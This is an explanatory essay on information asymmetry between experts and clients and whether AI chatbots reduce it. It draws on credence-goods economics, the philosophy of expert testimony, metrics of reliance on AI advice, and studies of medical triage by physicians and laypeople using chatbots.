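# Do AI explanation tools shrink the information gap between experts and laypeople?

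## What experts know that clients do not, and the claim that chatbots close the gap

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a dealing knows something relevant that the other does not. Anyone who hires an expert normally faces it. A dentist knows whether a tooth needs filling and the patient does not, and lawyers and financial advisers have the same advantage over their clients. Laypeople, meaning people without training in the field in question, have mostly coped by trusting the expert, paying for a second opinion or going without help. Chatbots have added another option by explaining a diagnosis, a contract or a pension to anyone who asks, in as much detail as the person wants. Some economists and journalists now argue that this will strip experts of much of their advantage. Whether it does depends on what laypeople can do with the explanations they get.

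A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its developers train it to make these predictions on vast amounts of text, then train it further to give answers that human or automatic graders score highly. Training makes true answers more likely but does not guarantee them, and false answers read as fluently as true ones.

### From used cars to credence goods

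In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to work out how an information gap affects a market. An owner who has driven a car for a while has a good idea whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep their cars. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

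A little arithmetic shows how far this can go. Let quality $x$ be spread evenly between 0 and 2, and let a car of quality $x$ be worth $x$ to its owner and $\tfrac{3}{2}x$ to a buyer, so that every car ought to change hands. At a price $p$ (up to 2) only owners whose cars have quality $p$ or less will sell, and the average car on offer has quality $p/2$. To a buyer that average car is worth

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\cdot\tfrac{p}{2}=\tfrac{3}{4}p,$$

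which is less than the price. Above 2 every car is for sale, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So nobody buys at any price, although each car would be worth half as much again to its new owner. Trade resumes in the same model if buyers and sellers are equally ignorant, because both sides then bargain over the average. What kills the market is the difference in knowledge. Akerlof accordingly counts two losses from dishonesty: the money that cheated buyers lose, and the honest business that never takes place.

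Before 1973, economists already classified goods by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, illustrates these categories with petrol (everyone knows what it is), clothes (the shopper has to inspect them) and wine (the drinker learns by drinking it). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, by Darby and Karni (1973), added the credence good. Unlike a used car, whose quality the buyer eventually discovers, a credence good is a service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it, such as a repair or a medical treatment.

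*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) gives the example of a car with a leaking cooler. The cheap repair is a new gasket and the expensive one is a new cooler. Undertreatment is replacing only the gasket when the car needs a new cooler, and the leak comes back within days. Overtreatment is fitting a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough. Overcharging is fitting a gasket and billing for a cooler. The driver will eventually notice undertreatment, but after the other two frauds the car runs perfectly, so the driver is satisfied.

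One piece of folk advice is to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses this advice to show how preventing one fraud can lead to another. Suppose a car needs only a new gasket, and the driver pays only if the car runs. If nobody inspects the work, a dishonest mechanic will fit the gasket and bill for a cooler, because fitting a cooler would waste the part. If the driver asks for the old part, the mechanic's best remaining fraud is to fit a new cooler unnecessarily. The old part proves that the mechanic replaced something, but only a driver who can read the damage can tell from it whether the replacement was necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that a customer who can make the diagnosis may face no credence-goods problem.

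These frauds are common enough to matter. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report a field experiment in which one patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them (27.8%) recommended treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite an older Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. Medical families differ from others in more than knowledge, and a surgeon may have other reasons to be careful with a colleague, so this is weak evidence that knowledge protects patients. It does show how much patients could gain if a chatbot could give them the advantages of having a doctor in the family.

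### "The end of the rip-off economy"

In October 2025 The Economist argued in "The end of the rip-off economy" that chatbots help close this gap. Fodor's *Consumers are now better equipped to fight the ancient art of the "rip-off"* summarises the argument that, with a "genius in our pocket", customers can resist sellers who profit from their ignorance, as passengers with maps on their phones already resist taxi drivers who take the long way round. Most of the article's numbers appear in The world this wiki's *Information asymmetries*, a digest of the magazine's coverage compiled by a language model. About 25% of American consumer spending goes on goods and services with severe information asymmetries, down from 30% at the turn of the millennium. A 2024 study for the British government estimated that citizens lose 2.5% of GDP a year to shoddy or defective purchases.

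The digest then lists what AI has added. CarEdge haggles with car dealers for buyers, and Pruvo watches refundable hotel bookings and rebooks when the price drops. Ryan Shea and colleagues at Columbia University found that people negotiated better over used cars and rents after interacting with an AI model. Weixin Liang's *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) covers 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American agency that passes financial complaints to banks and lenders. It found that by late 2024 about 18% of complaints showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Minkyu Shin of City University of Hong Kong analysed over a million complaints to the same agency and found that 49% of the AI-assisted ones won relief, compared with 40% of those that people wrote alone.

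Most of the fall from 30% to 25% must predate chatbots, so it is evidence about the internet and only weakly supports the claim about chatbots. The internet's successes also depended on records of the specific purchase or on reviews by customers who could judge what they had bought. Carfax, a vehicle-history service, gives a buyer the record of the car being sold, and a map shows a passenger the route of their own ride. Tripadvisor works because diners know after a meal whether it was bad and can tell others. A patient who gets a needless filling doesn't find out that it was needless and so can't warn others, though ratings may still restrain a dentist in other ways. A chatbot can explain when dentists fill teeth, but it has no record of the patient's tooth unless the patient supplies one.

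The nine-point difference in the complaint figures may not be due to AI help, since people who use AI for a complaint may be more persistent than others or have better cases. Even if the help does cause the difference, it may do so by producing a better letter, without teaching the sender anything about lending.

In *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) has since made a broader version of the claim. He expects AI to help customers search, understand what they buy and defend themselves when things go wrong, in markets where firms profit from contracts that are hard to compare and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. That seems right for cancelling a subscription, where the customer knows what they want and lacks only patience. Helping a patient avoid an unnecessary operation is harder. According to the digest, The Economist also expected in its article that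 sellers would fight back. Companies are already working on "generative engine optimisation", which means getting chatbots to give information that favours their products.

Many people already take expert questions to chatbots, though good recent figures are scarce. *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (Mendel, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2024 survey of 2,002 Americans, in which 32% had asked a language model a health question and 96% had used a search engine for one. The 32% is inflated because the respondents came from Prolific, a research-recruitment site whose members tend to be good with technology. Even so, it is probably far too low now, after almost three years of growth. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites company reports from 2024 in which between 62% and 74% of younger American adults used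 generative AI to manage their finances. One of the companies, Cleo AI, sells an AI finance app. The Economist drew on a survey by the software firm Clio in which more than half of consumers "have used or would use" AI to answer a legal question, a figure that includes people who are willing to use it but haven't.

### Access, understanding, verification, outcome

The claim that chatbots close the gap combines four separate achievements: having access to information, understanding it, verifying a particular claim by some test other than trust in its source, and getting a better outcome from the expert. A person can achieve one of these without the next.

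People often don't read information even when they have access to it. Page cites a study that tracked 48,154 visitors to the sites of 90 software companies, where anyone could read the licence agreement. Between 0.1% and 0.2% of potential buyers opened it for at least one second. A chatbot will shorten the contract, which should help, but the customer must still think to ask, and must understand what giving up the right to sue would mean in a future dispute.

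Suppose a doctor tells a patient that their irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. A chatbot can explain that this is a beat that starts too early, in one of the heart's lower chambers, and the patient may then understand the condition well. But checking whether the patient has it means reading a recording of the heart, which takes training. A chatbot might offer a reading as well, but the patient would have to trust that second opinion too, without having tested either one.

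Financial advice is sometimes easy to check. A saver can compare the fee schedules of two funds and see that the adviser's choice costs more each year, without having to trust the adviser or a chatbot. But spotting bad advice may not help the saver find good advice. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an undercover audit of life-insurance agents in India in which the rate of suitable recommendations was as low as 5%. A client there who caught one agent giving bad advice and went to another would very likely have received another bad recommendation. Experiments on credence-goods markets can test how knowledge affects the bargain between client and expert.

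The claim that chatbots close the gap depends most on verification, which is also where their help is most ambiguous. Erlei points out that a consumer who uses a language model as the main source of expertise has acquired a new expert whom they cannot adequately evaluate. A patient who could not judge a dentist's advice now has to judge the chatbot's as well, and the two may disagree.

### Choosing whom to believe

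Philosophers had worked on this problem for decades before chatbots existed. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that the layperson has not carried out the inquiry behind the expert's belief, lacks the competence to do so, cannot weigh the evidence it produced, and may be unable even to follow it. But the layperson can have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons, and Hardwig thinks this is enough to make the belief rational. He also argues that deference, accepting a claim because of who or what made it, is often more rational than thinking for oneself, because life is too short to master every field and opinions formed on a few hours' reading are crude and untested. He adds in a footnote that a patient should not make a diagnosis alone, nor "read up some about his problem" and then make one. People now use chatbots to do almost exactly this.

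Hardwig's argument is persuasive about competence, but it does little to help the driver at the garage, whose mechanic knows that a new gasket would be enough and may still recommend a more expensive repair. It also doesn't explain what to do when experts disagree, a problem Hardwig acknowledges and sets aside.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who faces two experts who contradict each other and has no opinion of their own to judge by. The novice could try to settle the question directly, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later contribution to the debate, calls this extremely unpromising because training gives experts such an edge. Goldman instead looks for evidence about the experts and lists five sources of it: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), their interests and biases,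 and their track records. A chatbot helps with some of these kinds of evidence but produces only a convincing imitation of others.

Chatbots produce arguments more freely than anything else. Goldman notes that much of an expert's argument is esoteric, meaning that outsiders cannot assess its truth, either because they do not understand the words or because they understand them and still cannot tell. Chatbots are very good at explaining the words, but they mostly leave outsiders unable to judge whether the claims are true, as with the patient's heartbeat. A novice can also learn something from how an argument goes. If one expert meets every objection and the other never manages a reply, that is some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think the first knows more. A chatbot helps here, because the patient can ask it for objections to the filling and see how the dentist answers them. Goldman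 trusts quick and smooth delivery much less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too. Chatbots answer quickly and smoothly on every subject, including those on which they are wrong, so laypeople cannot rely on hesitation to warn them of a mistake.

Counting how many sources agree can mislead even when the sources are people. Goldman's examples are a guru whose followers repeat whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that reaches the listener from four people who all heard it from someone else. Additional people who only repeat a claim should not add much support for it. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle behind these examples does not hold in general, but agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea. On either view, agreement among three chatbots adds little support for their answer, since their developers trained them on much of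 the same public text. A chatbot's report that most dentists would wait is more useful, provided the patient can trace it to actual dentists.

Chatbots help most reliably with questions about an expert's credentials and interests, because the answers lie outside the expert's field and a layperson can check them. A general-purpose chatbot holds no professional licence, but it can tell a client where to look up a dentist's. It can also explain that many financial advisers earn commission on what they sell, and suggest asking how much. Unlike the dentist, it earns nothing from a filling. Users seem to have noticed something like this. In Mendel and colleagues' follow-up survey in early 2024, the 281 respondents rated language models as less biased than search engines and less beneficial to advertisers. Those ratings were only impressions, and a seller who had learned to steer a chatbot's answers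 would want users to keep thinking it was neutral.

A track record should be the best evidence of a chatbot's reliability, and testers can compile one by asking it questions with known answers. An individual user can hardly do so from experience, because a chatbot's advice is itself often a credence good. If the chatbot advises against a filling and the tooth starts to ache, the patient learns that the advice was probably wrong. But if it endorses an unnecessary filling, the tooth feels fine, and the patient trusts both the dentist and the chatbot a little more next time.

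## How to measure whether a layperson is checking advice or only following it

A patient who accepts a chatbot's correct answer may have checked it or may just have believed it. Telling which requires many answers, some of them wrong. Someone who can check will accept right answers more often than wrong ones, while someone who only follows advice will accept both equally often. Experimenters therefore choose AI answers already known to be right or wrong, show them to people, and record which ones they accept. Each judgement falls into one of four categories, because the answer is either right or wrong and the person either accepts or rejects it.

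| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | correct acceptance | underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | overreliance | correct rejection |

Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Both words describe outcomes and don't imply that the user was foolish. A patient who follows a chatbot that is right 95% of the time and gets a wrong answer has overrelied in this sense, even if following it was sensible. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition for roughly this reason. They want to separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

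Discernment comes close to measuring that choice. If $r$ is the share of right answers a person accepts and $w$ is the share of wrong answers they accept, then

$$\text{discernment} = r - w.$$

Someone who accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones has a discernment of 50 percentage points. Someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin has a discernment of zero.

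False trust is the share of the answers a person accepted that were in fact wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, use it as a main measure. It depends on the user and also on $a$, the share of the AI's answers that are right:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-a)\,w}{a\,r + (1-a)\,w}.$$

The risk that an accepted answer is wrong matters in practice because the user may act on it. But as Palod and colleagues point out, a user can minimise this risk by rejecting everything. Any test that counts only the errors people catch has the same flaw. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and taking marks off candidates who "correct" them.

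Even high discernment doesn't prove that a person checked the advice, because the wrong answers in an experiment may simply be worse written. Zero discernment is easier to interpret, since it means that any checking the person did was ineffective.

### High accuracy without any checking

Many researchers report something simpler. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and the commonest measure, in 16 of them, was the accuracy of people's final decisions. For yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one,

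$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w).$$

Suppose a person accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time. Both $r$ and $w$ are 1, so the person scores 90% with zero discernment, and would get the same score without reading the answers.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the general case. If a person accepts a share $A$ of all answers and cannot tell right from wrong, their expected accuracy is

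$$(1-a) + (2a-1)A.$$

With a model that is right 90% of the time, accepting half its answers gives 50% accuracy and accepting all of them gives 90%. A more persuasive tone could therefore raise users' accuracy by up to 40 percentage points without anyone learning to spot an error. The formula also implies that a person with no discernment cannot be expected to do better than the AI working alone. People who do better with AI than without it may therefore only be deferring more, but people who reliably do better than the AI must be contributing something of their own.

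### The same user with a better model

Suppose a user accepts 75% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens when this user sees 2,000 answers from a poor model and 2,000 from a good one.

| | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 750 of 1,000 | 1,425 of 1,900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 600 of 1,000 | 60 of 100 |
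| Discernment | 15 points | 15 points |
| False trust | 600 of 1,350 (44%) | 60 of 1,485 (4%) |
| Accuracy | 57.5% | 73.3% |

False trust falls from 44% to 4% and accuracy rises by almost 16 points, but the user's skill has not changed. The numbers for the poor model are realistic. In one of Palod and colleagues' groups, half the answers were right, people accepted 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones, and false trust was 43.9%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who received explanations with the AI's advice overrode only 37.7% of the wrong advice.

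With a better model, this user will act on far fewer wrong answers, but their doubts will be less useful. With the poor model, 400 of the 650 answers the user rejects are wrong. With the good model, only 40 of 515 are, so the user would do better to accept everything and be right 95% of the time. The exception is when accepting a wrong answer does at least twelve times as much harm as rejecting a right one, since the user rejects 475 right answers to catch 40 wrong ones. That could be true of major surgery, but it is hardly true of most questions people ask a chatbot.

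As models improve, people gain more from deferring to them and less from weak checking. A patient in that position gets better advice but is no better at spotting bad advice, and still accepts 60% of the remaining errors.

### Starting from the person's own answer

Acceptance can also mislead when the user already held the same view as the AI. If a patient already thinks a tooth is fine and the chatbot agrees, accepting its advice doesn't show that it influenced them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases for this reason.

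Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with the problem by having people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They count only the cases where exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at the start. That gives two measures:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switches to the right advice}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the AI right}}$$

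$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person keeps their right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the AI wrong}}$$

A person who used advice perfectly would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always deferred would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never deferred would get the reverse scores.

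Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, those who got its verdict without an explanation adopted right advice 29.6% of the time and resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time. They therefore followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as right advice. The difference, about 1.5 points, measures their discernment in these disagreements. They mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised, so the paper's interpretation of the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice seems too generous.

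*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found stubbornness more widely in a reanalysis of ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The difference, 14 points, is their discernment, which is better but still low. In the fake-review dataset, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people were right 51% of the time, so people could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice, without getting any better at judging it.

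Berger and colleagues measure the ability to tell good advice from bad with a statistic from signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick out a signal from noise:

$$d' = z(r) - z(w),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It corrects a weakness of simple subtraction. A user who accepts 75% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has the same 15-point discernment as one who accepts 99% and 84%, but $d'$ is about 0.4 for the 75% user and 1.3 for the 99% user. The higher figure makes sense, because the 99% user hardly ever rejects a right answer, so a rejection from that user is a strong warning.

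Schoeffer and colleagues note that asking people for an answer before showing them the advice may anchor them on their first guess, and that outside the laboratory people often see the advice before they have formed a view. Relative self-reliance is also hard to apply to laypeople because it covers only people whose first answer was right, and a patient with no idea what an irregular heartbeat means could only have got it right by luck.

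### Confidence and the Brier score

People can also state how sure they are that an answer is right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right: when a well-calibrated person says 70%, the answer turns out to be right about 70% of the time. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts, turns confidence into a mark. If $p_i$ is the person's confidence in answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then over $N$ answers

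$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Zero is perfect, and higher is worse.

Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, nine of them right. Anna says she is 90% sure of each. Her calibration is perfect, and her Brier score is $(9 \times 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09$. Ben is 100% sure of eight of the right answers and 50% sure of the other two, one of which is wrong. His calibration is also perfect and his average confidence is also 90%, but his Brier score is $(0.25 + 0.25)/10 = 0.05$. Ben has narrowed the error down to two answers. Anna knows how often the chatbot is right but can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, so she has zero discernment.

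The Brier score reflects this difference between Anna and Ben, but it has the same problem as false trust when the model is better. Someone who always states the model's true accuracy scores 0.25 when the model is right half the time and 0.0475 when it is right 95% of the time. Brier scores therefore compare people fairly only when they have judged the same answers.

### Physicians with an AI assistant

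*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applied Schemmer and colleagues' measures to 46 physicians in dermatology, 43 of whom had finished their specialist training. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians first chose an answer alone. They then saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines and a textbook before a language model answers. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

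Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse. The physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. Their discernment in these disagreements was therefore about 29 points, far above that of the people judging hotel reviews, so their training probably helped.

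Even with the assistant's help, the physicians did not beat it. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who copied every answer could have expected to score about five points above the assisted average. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physicians were right in 48 (52%) before seeing its answer and 31 (34%) afterwards.

The cited passages had a lot to do with which advice the physicians followed:

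| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after an initial error | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice after a correct initial answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

In these disagreements, physicians found support for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, so perceived support was some evidence that an answer was right. But when they thought a passage supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question, and that physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

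Twenty-three decisions is a very small sample, and the citations were not assigned at random. A physician already leaning towards CORA's answer may have read the passages more favourably. Participants were also told not to consult textbooks, colleagues or other AI tools, so the study measured how well physicians judge an answer from what is on the screen. They might have caught more errors with a textbook open.

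Still, these physicians were working in their own field, and on the questions CORA got wrong, they did worse with its help than without it. Expertise evidently doesn't guarantee that a person will filter out an AI's errors. Laypeople would probably do even worse, because the physicians who avoided CORA's errors did so by reaching the right answer first.

### What a study's design allows it to show

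Chanda and colleagues compared physicians' performance with their own performance moments earlier, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice. Any decent reference work might also have produced some of it, since no group had guidelines or a search engine without CORA. Studies of laypeople also have to choose a comparison group. A group with no help at all is easy to outperform and unrealistic, because almost everyone already has a search engine. Comparing a chatbot with a search engine shows what the chatbot adds. To learn whether it closes the gap with experts, researchers need a group that gets advice from a human expert, since someone who simply defers to a good dentist may do better than someone who checks a chatbot's answers badly. Guo and colleagues also recommend comparing the results with the higher of two scores, the person's alone and the AI's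 alone, which requires few extra resources.

The share of wrong answers matters just as much. If the AI is nearly always right, people who trust every answer score very well, so Palod and colleagues made four of each participant's eight answers wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI with 86% accuracy but chose reviews on which it was right half the time. In the physician study, CORA made only its natural errors, which is more realistic but left just 48 decisions for measuring resistance to wrong advice. With a model that is right 95% of the time, an experimenter would need about 1,000 answers to collect 50 wrong ones.

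Planting errors solves that problem but makes false trust look far worse than it would be in daily use. A reader can use $r$ and $w$ from such a study to recalculate false trust for a better model, as in the 2,000-answer example. This assumes that people would behave the same way with the better model, and they may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on very capable systems and too little on weak ones. Behaviour also changes with practice, as users grow complacent, tire of warnings or learn where the tool fails, so a 20-minute experiment is weak evidence about someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools and found that only 51 dealt with changes of this kind.

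Participants with nothing at stake may accept or reject answers without reading them. To prevent this, Palod and colleagues paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a $3 fee. Payments like these reward catching an error and accepting a right answer equally. A patient deciding about an operation may think accepting wrong advice is much worse than rejecting right advice, and could reasonably be more suspicious than they would be in an experiment.

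Finally, it matters whether participants could have solved the task themselves, because someone who knows the answer can check the AI's answer against it and ignore any explanation. Palod and colleagues therefore gave high-school graduates problems they could follow but mostly could not solve, taken from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Among participants who saw only the AI's answer, those who said they already knew the solution correctly judged whether the AI was right 80% of the time. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged correctly 46.7% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

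Raees and Papangelis criticise the field for relying on laypeople and online crowd workers, who took part in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. That criticism is fair for research on professional tools. But laypeople are the right participants for testing whether AI narrows the gap between experts and clients, as long as experts know more than they do about the task. Spotting fake hotel reviews doesn't meet that condition, because there is no profession whose advice on it the public has to take on trust.

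## How good the advice is when laypeople do the asking

Experiments on reliance usually give people a finished answer to judge. Outside the laboratory, laypeople have to write the question first, which is hard because they must decide which facts to mention without knowing which ones matter. A doctor can ask about facts the patient leaves out, but a chatbot mostly works with whatever the patient types.

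### From the model's knowledge to the patient's answer

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how often the right answer was lost between the model and the patient. They recruited 1,298 British adults and asked them to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and each mixed the important symptoms with irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history. Participants answered two questions: which health service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions had led them to choose it. Three doctors had already agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

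The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, each of which produced 600 responses. Three groups talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as that of Britain's National Health Service. Separately, the researchers gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same two questions. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

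| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the rate of identifying a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points when participants did the asking, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer. The second drop is more surprising, since the relevant condition was already on the participant's screen. Participants failed to list a relevant condition after roughly half or more of the conversations that mentioned one.

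The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. All four groups did about equally badly at choosing a health service. They were right in 43% of responses, compared with 20% from guessing, and tended to underestimate the urgency. The models alone chose the right service 56.3% of the time on average, so even someone who copied a fully informed model would often have chosen the wrong service.

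Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other explanations. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

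Participants were also only slightly better than chance at verifying the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct, so a participant picking from them at random could expect to be right that often. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, an improvement of less than five percentage points.

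We can roughly estimate discernment if we assume that every condition participants listed came from the chatbot. On that assumption, they kept about 69% of the correct suggestions and 56% of the wrong ones, a discernment of 13 points. This is close to the 14 points Berger and colleagues found across ten other datasets. The real figure may differ because participants could also list conditions they had thought of themselves, but they seem to have had little ability to tell good suggestions from bad.

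Some participants seem to have judged the model's suggestions by how it came across. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another apparently held back some information and used it afterwards to test the model's suggestions, which was much cleverer. If a suggested condition also explains a symptom that the model was never told about, that is some evidence for the suggestion, though not much. A layperson could do this with any chatbot, but they would need to know, or find out elsewhere, which symptoms the condition causes.

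### How far the result carries

The researchers tested models from 2024 and collected their data between August and October of that year. When the University of Oxford (2026) announced the results in February 2026, Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warned that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports her warning for the models it tested, but it is much weaker evidence about the models in use when the results came out.

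Its participants were also imagining an illness, and were paid £2.25 to take part. Someone in real pain can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to keep asking. They may also be too frightened to describe the pain clearly. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues argue in *Symptom checkers* (2026) that written cases are not good enough for testing such tools, and that researchers should recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms at home as they occur.

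Many newer studies have a second language model play the patient, which is cheaper than recruiting real people. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did. How well the simulated patients did on a scenario was also unrelated to how well real people did on it. Studies with simulated users therefore probably overstate how helpful chatbots are.

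A German trial from March 2024 suggests that poor questions can't fully explain the disappointing results. Its 600 participants read real patients' descriptions of their symptoms and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-treatment. They then saw advice on the same case from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again. The researchers had obtained the advice themselves, so participants didn't have to ask anything.

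Ada's advice raised laypeople's accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. Accuracy hardly changed with ChatGPT's advice, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. The starting figures are typical, since *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites earlier studies in which laypeople chose correctly 47% to 62% of the time.

Ada's users may have improved entirely because they deferred to a tool that deserved their trust, so the improvement doesn't show that they could check its advice. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), and people who simply copied it would have done better than its users did. In interviews that accompanied the trial, some people judged the tools by their source. They trusted Ada because they assumed that an approved medical device must have reliable data behind it, and distrusted ChatGPT because they didn't know where its information came from.

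### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Newer models recognise emergencies well when a researcher describes the case. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten simulated cases. Both recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS's online symptom checker underestimated one. Less urgent cases can be harder. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies but chose the right level of urgency in only 45.5% of its 112 answers overall.

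Ramaswamy and colleagues reached a much more alarming result in Nature Medicine in 2026. They reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions, recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) broke this figure down in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. It represents 33 failures in 64 answers, which covered only four case descriptions in 16 variations each. Each description was of either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures.

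Ramaswamy and colleagues also used a multiple-choice format. The model had to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department immediately. It could use only the information in the message and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues at first blamed this format for the failures, and they had strong evidence from one asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose D in 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words.

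They then ran a fuller test with six models and 60 of the original case descriptions. For some runs, they reworded the cases as a patient might, without changing the facts.

| Question and answer format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the exam rules, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
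| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

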